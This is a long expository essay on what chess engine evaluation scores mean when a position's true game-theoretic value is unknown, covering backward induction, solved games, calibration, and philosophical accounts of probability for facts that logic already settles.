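# What a game engine's evaluation score means when the true value of the position is unknown

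## The true value of a position and the score an engine gives it

A chess engine is a program that analyses positions, chooses moves and reports a score, which is a number for how well one side stands. A score of +1.30, for example, means that White has an advantage equivalent to slightly more than an extra pawn. Programs for Go, Othello and other board games produce similar numbers. The best chess engines have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and players now routinely consult their scores as a reference.

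Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so the rules alone determine the result of any position if both sides play perfectly: White wins, Black wins, or the game is a draw. That result is the position's *true value*, which game theorists also call its game-theoretic or minimax value. For most positions nobody knows it. The engine cannot work it out either, so it gives the position a graded score. The question is whether such scores behave like sound degrees of belief about a mathematical fact that is already fixed.

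### Backward induction

The definition of the true value starts from finished games. Write +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win, and give every position in which the game is over its own result. All other positions get their values from the positions one move further on:

- If it is White's turn, v(P) is the largest of the values v(P′), where P′ runs over the positions White can reach in one move.
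- If it is Black's turn, v(P) is the smallest of those values.

In a game without draws, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) gives this rule for game trees.

In a small example, White has two moves, A and B. After A, Black has four replies, all of which end the game. White wins after three of them, and Black wins after the fourth. After B, Black has two replies, and both end in a draw.

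- After A, Black takes the smallest of +1, +1, +1 and −1, so the value is −1.
- After B, Black takes the smallest of 0 and 0, so the value is 0.
- White takes the larger of −1 and 0, so the value of the starting position is 0, a draw.

White wins three of the six possible games and Black wins only one, yet the position is a draw and move A loses. The true value does not depend on how many continuations White wins. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, provides a real example of the last step. According to *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025), one of the seven opening moves wins for the first player, two draw and four lose. The largest of these values is a win, so the empty board is a win for the first player.

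The recursion works only if every game ends. Before July 2014, a player had to claim a draw by repetition or under the fifty-move rule, so two players who never claimed one could play on forever. FIDE, the international chess federation, then made the draw automatic after a fivefold repetition, or after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws*, Yim (2026) proved that no game under the current rules can last longer than 17,697 single moves. Backward induction from the end of the game therefore reaches every legal position.

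A position's true value depends on these details of the rules. Two boards that look identical can have different true values if the fifty-move count has nearly run out on one of them, so a "position" must include such counters as well as the pieces. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) computed the values of small Go boards under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier whole-board position. On the 4×7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler repetition rule that earlier solvers used, but wins by only 12 under the stricter one.

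It follows from the definition that players cannot improve the true value of their position by moving. The best move preserves it, and every other move either preserves it or makes it worse. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) accordingly define a blunder as a move that worsens the true value for the player who makes it, and point out that every position has at least one move that is not a blunder. An engine's score, unlike the true value, may rise after a strong move.

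### Out of reach, but not undecidable

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that began the field of computer chess, describes this procedure and shows why it is impractical. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives about 1,000 ways to play one move for each side. Over a game of 40 moves by each side, that makes 10^120 possible games from the starting position. He wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about 10^106. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 10^97 years. Storing an answer for each position instead of tracing each game greatly reduces the work, because many games pass through the same positions, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10^43 positions.

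A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of them correctly, however long it runs. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic*, proved that the question of who wins is undecidable in the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. They showed how to arrange the cards so that play carries out any chosen computer program step by step, and the first player wins if and only if that program eventually stops. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can determine for every such arrangement who wins. This holds even though the rules force every move in the construction.

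*Universality of Infinite Chess* (Bolan and Tsevas, 2026) shows that on an infinite board with infinitely many pieces, there are positions that a program can fully describe and one side can win, although no program can play the winning moves. Ordinary chess does not have this problem, because the board is finite and games end. A program of a few dozen lines could compute the value of any position if it had enough time.

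The same problem arises in mathematics. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a question that the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter: does a given statement have a proof of at most n symbols? A computer can always settle this by checking all 2^n strings of that length, but for n = 1,000 the universe would burn out before the search finished. Aaronson argues that such a large gap between feasible and infeasible tasks should count as a difference in kind, even though both are "computable" in Turing's sense.

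In the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, a formula gives the true value of a position without a search. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a formula, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated. Theorems exist only for chess generalized to boards of any size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved, as Aaronson relates, that this general game is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no method handles all large boards in a time that grows as a fixed power of their size. Their proof does not rule out a short formula for the eight-by-eight board, but there is no sign of one.

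### What is solved

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) defines the three degrees of solving a game that researchers distinguish. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when we know the true value of its starting position, even if we don't know a strategy that achieves it. It is *weakly solved* when we also know such a strategy, and *strongly solved* when we know an optimal strategy from every legal position.

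Symmetry arguments can sometimes establish a position's value without identifying any good moves. Shannon gives one for a variant of chess in which a player may pass. If White has a winning move in the starting position, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of White's position and so has no winning move either. White therefore has at least a draw. The argument doesn't establish whether the value is a draw or a win, and the only move it identifies is the pass.

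Checkers and Othello are weakly solved, and Connect Four is strongly solved on the standard board. Takizawa (2023) reports in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is a draw. A weak solution guarantees the value of the starting position but need not show how to gain more if the opponent errs. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) proposes an intermediate level, which gives exact values for every position that can arise when one side plays optimally and the other plays any legal moves.

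As of late 2026, chess is not solved in any of the three senses, but its last stage is strongly solved. A *tablebase* is a database of the true values of all positions with few pieces, built by backward induction from checkmates. Tablebases are complete up to seven pieces, kings included, while a game begins with 32. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site, reports about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, nearly a hundred times as many. The site now offers part of the eight-piece table, 63 tebibytes that cover about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but roughly half of those that occur in practice. It does not expect the full table any time soon.

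### Where the score comes from

An engine can't search to the end of the game, so it judges positions along the way. A *static evaluation* scores a position without considering further moves. Shannon's example gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White is a pawn up and has five more legal moves and one more isolated pawn than Black, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

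Shannon called the smaller coefficients his own rough estimates and said that such principles have only statistical validity. Engines still express their scores on his scale, usually in *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn), but they no longer calculate them with his sum. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source engines, evaluates positions with a neural network and has used no hand-written evaluation since version 16.1. They add that a centipawn score is not a probability, although engines often convert it into an expected result using an S-shaped curve fitted to the particular engine. Many engines also report a *win-draw-loss estimate*, which gives the probability of each result.

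An engine that relied on static evaluation alone would play badly. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead for exactly one move, so counting the pieces at that moment is useless. The engine therefore looks ahead and evaluates the positions where its search stops. It then works back to the present position using the recursion that defines the true value, taking the largest value on White's turns and the smallest on Black's, to get a *backed-up score*. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions to evaluate. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White plays the first move, and the backed-up score is +1. The procedure is the same as backward induction, except that it starts from estimates instead of the results of finished games.

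*Alpha-beta pruning* reduces the number of positions this search evaluates without changing its result. Suppose the engine has already found that White's first move secures +1, and the first reply to the second move that it examines is the one worth −7. White will not choose the second move, whatever the other two replies are worth, so the engine skips them. How much it can skip depends on how early it examines good moves. With 30 legal moves per position and a search eight single moves deep, a full search evaluates about 660 billion positions, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering evaluates about 1.6 million.

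DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero instead get their scores from a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and +1 for the expected result. It starts out random and learns from *self-play*, games the program plays against itself. After each game, training moves the network's values for the positions that occurred toward the game's result. Games from similar positions can end differently, and the value that minimizes the squared error over many games is their average result. If White wins 50% of the self-play games from a certain kind of position, draws 40% and loses 10%, that value is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4.

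The search also averages. In Monte Carlo tree search, each pass starts at the present position and follows moves that have done well so far for the side making them, with a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the network and that the search has seldom tried. At each new position it reaches, the program computes the network's value and adds it to a running average for every position along the path. A table in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, contrasts self-play programs, which back up learned evaluations by averaging, with alpha-beta search, which backs up heuristic evaluations by minimax.

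In the small tree with moves A and B, if the search spread its visits evenly over Black's four replies to A, the average for A would be +0.5, against 0 for B, and the program would choose the losing move. But the search also favours moves that are good for Black, so its visits concentrate on the one winning reply and the average for A falls toward −1. A score taken early in this process still includes many visits to Black's weaker replies.

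However it is produced, the score depends on the engine and how long it has searched. A position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged must have matching true values. According to Hu and colleagues, Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on such relations using more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation. A later study by Martin and colleagues reproduced the deviations at the original search depth of ten single moves, but found the engine far more consistent when it searched deeper.

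### Calibration and resolution

Suppose an engine or a person assigns each position a probability that White can force a win. Each position either is or is not a win, so a single forecast of 60% cannot be shown right or wrong, but a collection of forecasts can. The forecasts are *calibrated to true values* if a fraction p of the positions given probability p are wins for White under perfect play. They are *calibrated to results* if White wins a fraction p of actual games between stated players from positions given probability p. Forecasts can easily pass one test and fail the other, because people and engines sometimes draw or lose won positions and lose drawn ones.

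Calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If four of ten tablebase positions are wins for White, a forecaster who gives each position a 40% chance of being a White win is perfectly calibrated. But we learn nothing about any of the positions beyond the overall frequency of wins, the *base rate*. The forecasts lack *resolution*, the extent to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently.

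The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures both qualities. It is the average, over all positions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A lower score is better. The table compares three forecasters on the ten positions. Two of them sort the positions into the same two groups of five, one with three wins and the other with one.

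| Forecaster | Group with 3 wins in 5 | Group with 1 win in 5 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The calibration error is the average squared distance between a forecast and the frequency of wins in its group. Resolution is the average squared distance between that frequency and the base rate, here 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A tablebase has a Brier score of 0 because it always gives the correct result, 1 or 0.

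The bold forecaster ranks the positions exactly as well as the cautious one but scores worse than the forecaster who knows only the base rate. A choice of moves would not reveal the fault, because the bold and cautious forecasters rank the two groups the same way. An engine can therefore be excellent at ordering positions even if its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

Kharma and Schintke's Go solver uses a probability of this kind to decide what to examine first. It estimates the probability that the player to move will win from 14 simple features, such as the number of stones and of endangered groups. They fitted the estimate to positions whose winners the solver had already proved, and tested it on boards left out of the fitting. They measured its accuracy by log loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the side that actually wins. Like the Brier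 score, log loss rewards resolution and punishes miscalibration. A constant forecast scored 0.70, almost the same as a coin-flip forecast (ln 2, or 0.69). The estimate averaged 0.13, which corresponds to giving the true winner a probability of about 88%. Only a proof settles a position, so a bad estimate would slow the solver down but would not change the values it reaches.

### Three values and a sliding scale

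That estimate concerns a yes-or-no fact, and its makers could check it against proofs. A chess engine's score for a middlegame position cannot be checked this way, and it is not even clear what fact the score estimates. Shannon wrote that an exact evaluation of chess would have only three possible values, while his approximate one has a more or less continuous range. He thought this was "as it should be", because a player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while one who is a pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. This difference in difficulty does not exist for players who never err. Shannon imagined a game between two such players, who look over the pieces for a moment before one resigns or they agree to a draw.

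His defence of the sliding scale is thus about how difficult a position is for fallible players, which is not part of its true value. A position that an engine scores at +0.70 has a true value of win, draw or loss, and chess has no chance events that could make that value vary. If the score is a degree of belief about the true value, it represents uncertainty about something already determined by the rules of chess.

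## Can a fact that logic already settles have a probability?

Suppose a player studies a middlegame position and gives a probability of 0.6 that White can force a win. According to the standard theory of probability, that number is wrong whatever the position is. The argument has three premises:

- A rational person's probabilities obey the axioms of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1.
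- The player is certain of the rules of chess and of where the pieces stand.
- The rules and the placement of the pieces logically imply the position's true value.

Let R be the rules together with the position, and let W be "White can force a win". If the position is a win, R implies W, so "R and not W" is a contradiction and has probability 0. The player is certain of R, so P(W) is at least P(R and W) = P(R) − P(R and not W) = 1 − 0 = 1. If the position is not a win, the same steps with "not W" in place of W give P(W) = 0. Assigning W a probability of 0.6 is therefore incoherent in both cases.

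Rounding the number up or down does not help, because a player who is certain of a win in a drawn position also violates the axioms. Only a player who gives the right answer every time satisfies them. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what one already knows. It rules out *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

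A player who obeyed probability theory could not learn anything by analysing a position either. Under the usual rule for learning, someone who learns E replaces P(W) with the conditional probability P(W | E) = P(W and E) / P(E). But if E is something the player finds by analysis, such as "a rook check refutes the sacrifice", then R implies E, so E already had probability 1 and P(W | E) equals P(W).

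### The case for omniscience

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes the two well-known defences of the axioms as one of the main sources of pressure to accept logical omniscience. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed one of them, the *Dutch book argument*. Someone who gives W a probability of 0.6 should be willing to sell, for 61 cents, a bet that pays $1 if W is true. If the position is a win, the bet pays out in every logically possible case, and the seller is certain to lose 39 cents.

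James Joyce's *accuracy argument* uses errors instead of money. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, as the Brier score does, a probability of 0.6 for a won position has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 in every logically possible case, while a probability of 1 has none, so the player could have chosen a number guaranteed to be more accurate.

In both arguments, though, only someone who has already solved the position can see the guarantee. A bookmaker who also can't solve it won't know whether to buy or sell the bet.

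### Savage's remote digit

The statistician Leonard Savage did more than anyone to build the modern theory of *personal probability*, which treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief. He did not think people could live up to it. In a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage sums up the theory's ideal of complete advance planning in the proverb "Look before you leap", and says it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess in this way. He meant the theory for limited problems he called "small worlds".

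In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), Savage gave the problem its classic form, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. If a correct guess pays $10 and the computation costs $50, it is sensible to guess and to value the guess at about $1. But that valuation uses a probability of one in ten, which violates the axioms. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but said he could not prove it.

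Savage thus kept all three premises and accepted the conclusion. He thought departures from the theory were inevitable and some were even praiseworthy. The drawback is that a chess player can get no advice from the theory beyond "find the true value". Under the theory, 0.6 and 0.01 are equally wrong as probabilities for a position that is in fact won, although 0.6 is plainly the better guess.

### What is possible as far as one knows

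The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He gave up the premise that every logical truth must have probability 1. For Hacking, a statement needs probability 1 only if its falsehood is no longer *personally possible*, which means roughly that the person knows the statement is true. He did not assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. A player can therefore know the rules without knowing that the position is a win. For that player, it remains personally possible that the position is a draw, although this is logically impossible.

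Pettigrew defends this change by asking which possibilities should count when we call a choice irrational because some alternative was better in all of them. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to insure a house that never burns down, which is too harsh because the owner could not have known. Adding more possibilities makes the standard fairer, but if it counts only logically possible ones, it is still too harsh on a chess player, who lacks the result of a calculation just as the homeowner lacked information about the future. Pettigrew concludes that we should count every possibility the person has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, reasoning or some other means.

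Neither defence of the axioms then rules out the probability 0.6. If the position is a draw, which is personally possible, the bet on W does not pay out, so the seller no longer faces a certain loss. A probability of 1 would also have a squared error of 1 in that case, compared with 0.36 for a probability of 0.6, so neither number is more accurate in every case.

The axioms still apply wherever the player has seen an implication. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 that move A wins and only 0.2 that the position is a win, although she knows that a position with a winning move is a win. She should then be willing to pay 29 cents for a bet that returns $1 if A wins, and to sell for 21 cents a bet that returns $1 if the position is a win. If A wins, she collects $1 and pays out $1, so she is left with the 8 cents she lost on the prices. If A does not win, she collects nothing and may still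 have to pay out $1. She can work out for herself, without a stronger player's help, that she loses at least 8 cents in every case she considers possible.

One strange consequence of Hacking's reply concerns the impossible cases themselves. A contradiction implies every statement, so if the position is really a draw, the rules together with "White can force a win" (W) imply that the player will receive a billion dollars. Someone who gives W a probability of 0.6 should not therefore expect 600 million dollars, because the inference needs a proof that W contradicts the rules, and once she has that proof, W's probability drops to 0. Pettigrew takes no view on what an impossible world is. He requires only that every statement to which the person gives a probability be either true or false in each one.

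A more serious problem is that the theory permits too much. Someone who has never thought about a position has ruled out almost nothing, so almost any probabilities they assign will be coherent. Pettigrew responds by separating incoherence from laziness. He uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, to identify when we may criticize someone for failing to work something out. An ideal reasoner, with no limits on computation or memory, must still be omniscient, but whether we may criticize anyone else depends on the resources the calculation would have required.

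### Drawing a boundary around the reasoning

In Hacking's account, each person's history determines which implications count. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed an explicit boundary in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He assigns probabilities to a limited collection of sentences and requires them to respect only deductions made entirely within that collection.

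For a chess position, the collection might contain statements about the values of the position, White's candidate moves and Black's main replies, and the rule that links them. It would contain nothing about positions fifteen moves later. The player has to be fully coherent within the collection, so she could not give the position a lower probability of being won than she gives one of White's moves. But any proof of the position's true value depends on positions outside the collection, so nothing in the collection forces the probability of W to 0 or 1.

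Gaifman thus keeps the probability axioms but applies them relative to a limited part of logic. A probability is then relative to a collection of sentences as well as to a person. If the player adds a sentence describing a long forced line to the collection, 0.6 may become incoherent, although nothing about the position has changed. Two collections can also support different probabilities for the same statement, and no further fact determines which is the player's real opinion. Gaifman accepts this and argues that subjective probabilities do change with context.

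Hammond (2026) draws a similar boundary in decision theory. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* uses chess as an example of a problem that no player can analyse to the end. In Hammond's proposal, the player cuts the tree of continuations short, attaches a subjective evaluation to each point where it stops, and maximizes expected value within the shortened tree. After each move, the player discards the branches that the game can no longer reach, extends the rest and decides again. Hammond observes that recent chess programs base their Monte Carlo tree search on evaluations of this kind.

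Unlike Savage's version, this one gives a player a procedure to use at the board, but it takes the evaluations as given. Hammond recommends making them as reliable as the player's evidence and resources allow, and the rules for choosing within the shortened tree cannot correct bad ones.

### Good's dynamic probability

In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), I. J. Good used the name *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change as someone thinks or calculates, without new data. In the standard theory, if a hypothesis H implies E, then P(E | H) = 1. Good held that P(E | H) equals 1 only once someone has seen the implication.

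His examples were the millionth digit of π and the chess position. The definition of π determines the digit, but someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. Jean Guilloud and Martine Bouyer had computed a million decimals four years before Good's paper, and the millionth is a 1. Anyone who looks it up can give 1 a probability of 1 and the other digits 0, but 0.1 for each is still reasonable for someone who hasn't.

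Good thought that chess players analyse a position to improve the probabilities they assign to winning, drawing and losing, whereas omniscient players would learn nothing from analysis. In the small tree from the first section, for example, Black has four replies to White's move A, and A wins only if all four lose for Black. If White has not examined any of the replies, gives each an even chance of losing, and treats them as independent, the probability that A wins is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability rises to 1/8 when White finds that the first reply loses, to 1/4 when the second does, and to 1/2 when the third does. White then finds that the fourth reply wins for Black, and the probability falls to 0.

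Each of these numbers was reasonable when White held it, even though move A was losing all along. White also could not have predicted the direction of the next change, because at each step the average of the two possible new values equals the current one. Good thought dynamic probabilities should meet this condition.

Good gives up the same premise as Hacking, but he lets the probabilities themselves depend on how much calculation someone has done. The drawback is that no single set of probabilities describes a reasoner for longer than a moment, and even then the set may contain contradictions that nobody has noticed. Good did not supply a general procedure for revising such probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later presented an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines it over time.

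In Good's claim, the probability of winning could concern either the position's true value or the result of an actual game, and the difference matters for chess engines. The argument for omniscience has little force against assigning a probability to the result of a game between people, because the rules of chess do not imply which mistakes they will make. But the argument applies again if the players are two programs with fixed settings and no randomness. Their code then implies the result of the game just as the rules imply the true value, and an observer who has not run the programs is logically uncertain about the result.

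The two examples also differ in where the first probability comes from. A person who knows nothing about the millionth digit of π has no reason to favour any of the ten digits. But when White is a queen ahead in chess, nobody would give each of the three possible results a probability of one third. The player's first estimate has to come from experience with other positions.

### Frequencies in disguise

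That dependence on other positions leads to an objection from frequentists, who define a probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class of cases, the *reference class*. A single mathematical fact has no frequency, so frequentists regard talk of its probability as nonsense, according to *Probability interpretations*, an explainer on the website LessWrong. In their view, 0.6 describes a class of similar positions, 60% of which are wins, and the player has no probability that the position on the board is a win.

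The description fits many of the numbers well. Among the first million decimals of π, the digit 7 occurs 99,800 times, very close to one in ten. AlphaZero's training moves its values towards the average result of games from similar positions, and Kharma and Schintke fitted their Go estimate to a collection of positions whose winners they knew. Calibration tests also have to group positions.

But every position belongs to many classes, and someone has to choose one. Chris Leong, a commenter on the LessWrong explainer, suggested that a frequentist could take all the digits of π as the reference class, assuming that the person knows nothing about π and so ignores the digit's place. The suggestion works only because of that assumption, since the place determines the digit and the person ignores it only because they cannot use it.

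The choice of class depends on what someone has worked out. Take the number 1,000,003. About 7% of whole numbers of this size are prime, and about 14% of the odd ones are. The proportion rises to about 22% if we also leave out multiples of 3, and to about 27% if we then leave out multiples of 5. Someone who tests 1,000,003 for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 in turn moves through these four classes. All four percentages are correct frequencies for their classes. The frequency in the class that contains only 1,000,003 is also correct, and it is 100% because the number is prime.

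Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, recommended using the narrowest reference class for which one has reliable statistics. For a mathematical fact, that class depends on how far a person has calculated. The frequentist's probability therefore changes with calculation in the same way as Good's dynamic probability. The objection was supposed to make the reasoner's limits irrelevant, but those limits determine which class the frequentist uses.

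A random draw makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose someone is about to draw one of ten tablebase positions at random, and four of them are wins for White. Before the draw, a player can give a win a probability of 0.4 without violating any axiom, because the rules of chess do not imply which position will come up. Once the position is on the board, the rules imply its value, and the axioms permit only 0 or 1. Yet a player who cannot tell the wins from the others has learned nothing that helps her judge the position, and she would be foolish to accept worse odds than before. A strict frequentist has to say that her probability no longer exists. It is simpler to say that she still believes to degree 0.4 that the position is a win, and that the frequency is her reason. An engine is always in her situation after the draw, because it has to evaluate a position that is already on the board.

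Some facts have no obvious reference class. Most strong players believe that the starting position of chess is a draw, but there is only one such position. The starting positions of solved games make a poor class, since checkers and Othello are draws while Connect Four is a win for the first player. Games between strong engines are more relevant, and most end in draws, but their results are evidence about the true value, not a sample of true values. To infer the true value from these results, a player has to judge how often engines of that strength would fail to convert a won position.

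Frequencies from different classes can also conflict. Suppose 55% of positions with the same features as the present one are wins for White, and White has a move to a position from a class in which 65% are wins. A position is a win whenever one of its moves wins, so a player who sees this cannot give the present position a lower probability than the position after the move. She has to raise the first number or lower the second, but she cannot work out which from the frequencies, because each can be correct for its own class.

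## Four things a score could be about

If a player can reasonably believe to degree 0.6 that a position is won, an engine's score could express a belief of that kind. It could also express something else. When an engine reports +1.00 for a position, the number has at least four possible meanings:

- *Material equivalent*: White stands as well as a player who is a pawn ahead with everything else equal.
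- *Forecast*: White will win a certain share of games from this position between stated players.
- *Belief about the true value*: the position has a certain probability of being a win under perfect play.
- *Guide for choosing moves*: White should prefer this position to any position with a lower score.

People often confuse these meanings when they read a score. This usually does little harm, because a player who is a rook ahead normally has a won position and normally wins the game. But a score can be accurate in one sense and inaccurate in another, sometimes by a large margin.

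### Pawns as a unit

Engines still score positions in pawns, as Shannon did, and the best argument for taking the unit literally is that piece values can be estimated from the results of games. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, used one position from each of about three million Lichess games, leaving out positions where the next move was a capture. He fitted a logistic regression, which expresses the log odds of winning as a weighted sum. The sum included the difference between the players' ratings and the difference in the number of each kind of piece. He then divided each piece's weight by the pawn's, which gave 2.9 pawns for a knight, 3.2 for a bishop, 4.6 for a rook and 9.6 for a queen, close to the values in Shannon's formula.

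The size of the unit changes during a game, however. Between the 10th and 19th single moves, an extra queen improved a player's chances as much as a rating advantage of 379 points, and an extra pawn as much as 23 points. A queen was therefore worth more than 16 pawns. Between the 90th and 99th single moves the figures were 778 and 92, so a queen was worth about eight and a half. (These pawn values leave out a bonus for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.)

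Pav's weights also come entirely from results. He values a knight at 2.9 pawns because it raises the odds of winning as much as 2.9 pawns would. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, argue that an evaluation is essentially an educated guess about the likelihood of success. They think the habit of counting in pawns obscures this, and survives because material and success are so closely correlated in chess.

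Engine developers have since redefined the score in terms of winning chances instead of material. According to Stockfish's FAQ, they needed a new scale because the engine's neural network is much less tied to material than older evaluations were. A score of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself with one minute per side and 0.6 seconds added per move. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) uses the same convention. Material still provides a rule of thumb for reading the score, since +1.00 is roughly what White gains if Black starts the game without one of the pawns at the edge of the board (Lc0, 2023).

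### Whose games?

Programs play to win, so it makes sense for them to value a position by how often it leads to a win. *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess* (Ban, 2012) builds a theory of evaluation on this idea. Ban's program learned by adjusting its evaluation to predict the results of games between masters or between other programs. A top-rated program used the method for ten years and won several world championships. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who models the decisions of chess players, gets an S-shaped curve when he plots the average result of games against the score. According to his *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Ban also argued that an engine plays best if the evaluations in its search follow this curve. AlphaZero is trained to estimate the average result of self-play games directly, without first computing a score in pawns.

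A forecast is incomplete unless it specifies who is playing. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), Regan found that when two players rated about 2000 reach a position scored at +1.00, the side ahead takes about 70% of the points, counting a draw as half a point. A rating advantage of 150 points has the same effect. An extra pawn matters little between beginners but a great deal at world championship level, so the same score corresponds to different forecasts. There is no standard answer to the question "whose win expectation will you use?", which appears in the University at Buffalo course notes *Value and Points Expectation* (2025). According to *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), Lichess converts scores into chances with a curve fitted to players rated 2300, while Stockfish's curve comes from self-play.

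Leela's users can enter the ratings of both players, and the engine adjusts its win-draw-loss estimate to match. For slower games, its developers recommend adding 50 rating points for each doubling of the thinking time, because people make fewer mistakes when they think longer. Another setting is a compromise between what the developers call "realistic" and "objective" evaluation. The same engine can therefore give a grandmaster playing White a 35% chance of winning a position against another grandmaster and a 60% chance against an amateur. Both estimates may be calibrated to results between players with those ratings. The position still has only one true value, and changing the players' ratings gives no new evidence about it.

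### The same forecast with different beliefs

The clearest statement of a score as a belief about the true value comes from Othello. Buro, in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, defines the evaluation of a position as

P(win under perfect play | the position's features),

where the features are measurable properties such as the patterns of discs along the edges. In the terms of the previous section, the features pick out a reference class, and the evaluation is the proportion of true wins in it. The definition has a practical advantage. Searches sometimes have to compare positions from different stages of the game, and a probability of 0.7 means the same thing at every stage, whereas a lead of a certain size may be decisive late in the game and trivial early on.

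Buro's definition is about perfect play, but he could only compute true values near the end of the game. Much of his evidence came instead from the play of two imperfect Othello programs. He took about 60,000 games between early versions of them and labelled each position with its game's result. To bring the labels closer to the true values, the programs solved positions 20 moves before the end, and Buro used newer versions to find and correct obvious mistakes. He then carried the results back through the tree of all the games by minimax. He acknowledged that the labels still became less reliable towards the opening.

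Groups of positions with the same win rate can have very different proportions of true wins. Suppose White wins 42% of games from a group of positions, none of which is lost for White under perfect play. One possibility is that 20% of the positions are truly won and the rest are drawn, and that White wins 90% of games from the won positions and 30% from the drawn ones because Black makes mistakes. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Another possibility is that 40% of the positions are truly won and the rates are 90% and 10%, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A forecast of 42% is calibrated to results in both cases, even though the proportion of true wins is twice as high in the second.

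In general, let w be the proportion of positions that are truly won, a the rate at which White wins games from them, and b the rate at which White wins games from drawn positions. The overall rate r is

r = wa + (1 − w)b, so w = (r − b) / (a − b) whenever a and b differ.

For perfect players, a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula reduces to w = r. Fallible players can also produce w = r if the number of wins White misses happens to equal the number Black gives away, but w and r agree for every proportion of true wins only when the players are perfect.

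Without information about a and b, the forecast places no limit on w. A rate of 42% could come from positions that are all drawn, if White wins 42% of drawn positions, or from positions that are all won, if White converts only 42% of them. Results from a second, stronger pair of players would add another equation, but also two more unknown rates. Someone could measure a and b in endings with tablebases, though players may convert won middlegames at a quite different rate.

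The two numbers can differ even when everyone knows the true value. If a tablebase shows that an ending is a draw, the right degree of belief that White can force a win is 0. If the ending is hard for Black to defend, the right forecast for two club players might be a 30% chance that White wins.

### Only the order matters to minimax

The engine itself uses the score to pick a move. Gomboc and colleagues point out that a minimax search repeatedly checks whether one position is better than another, but never needs to calculate how much better.

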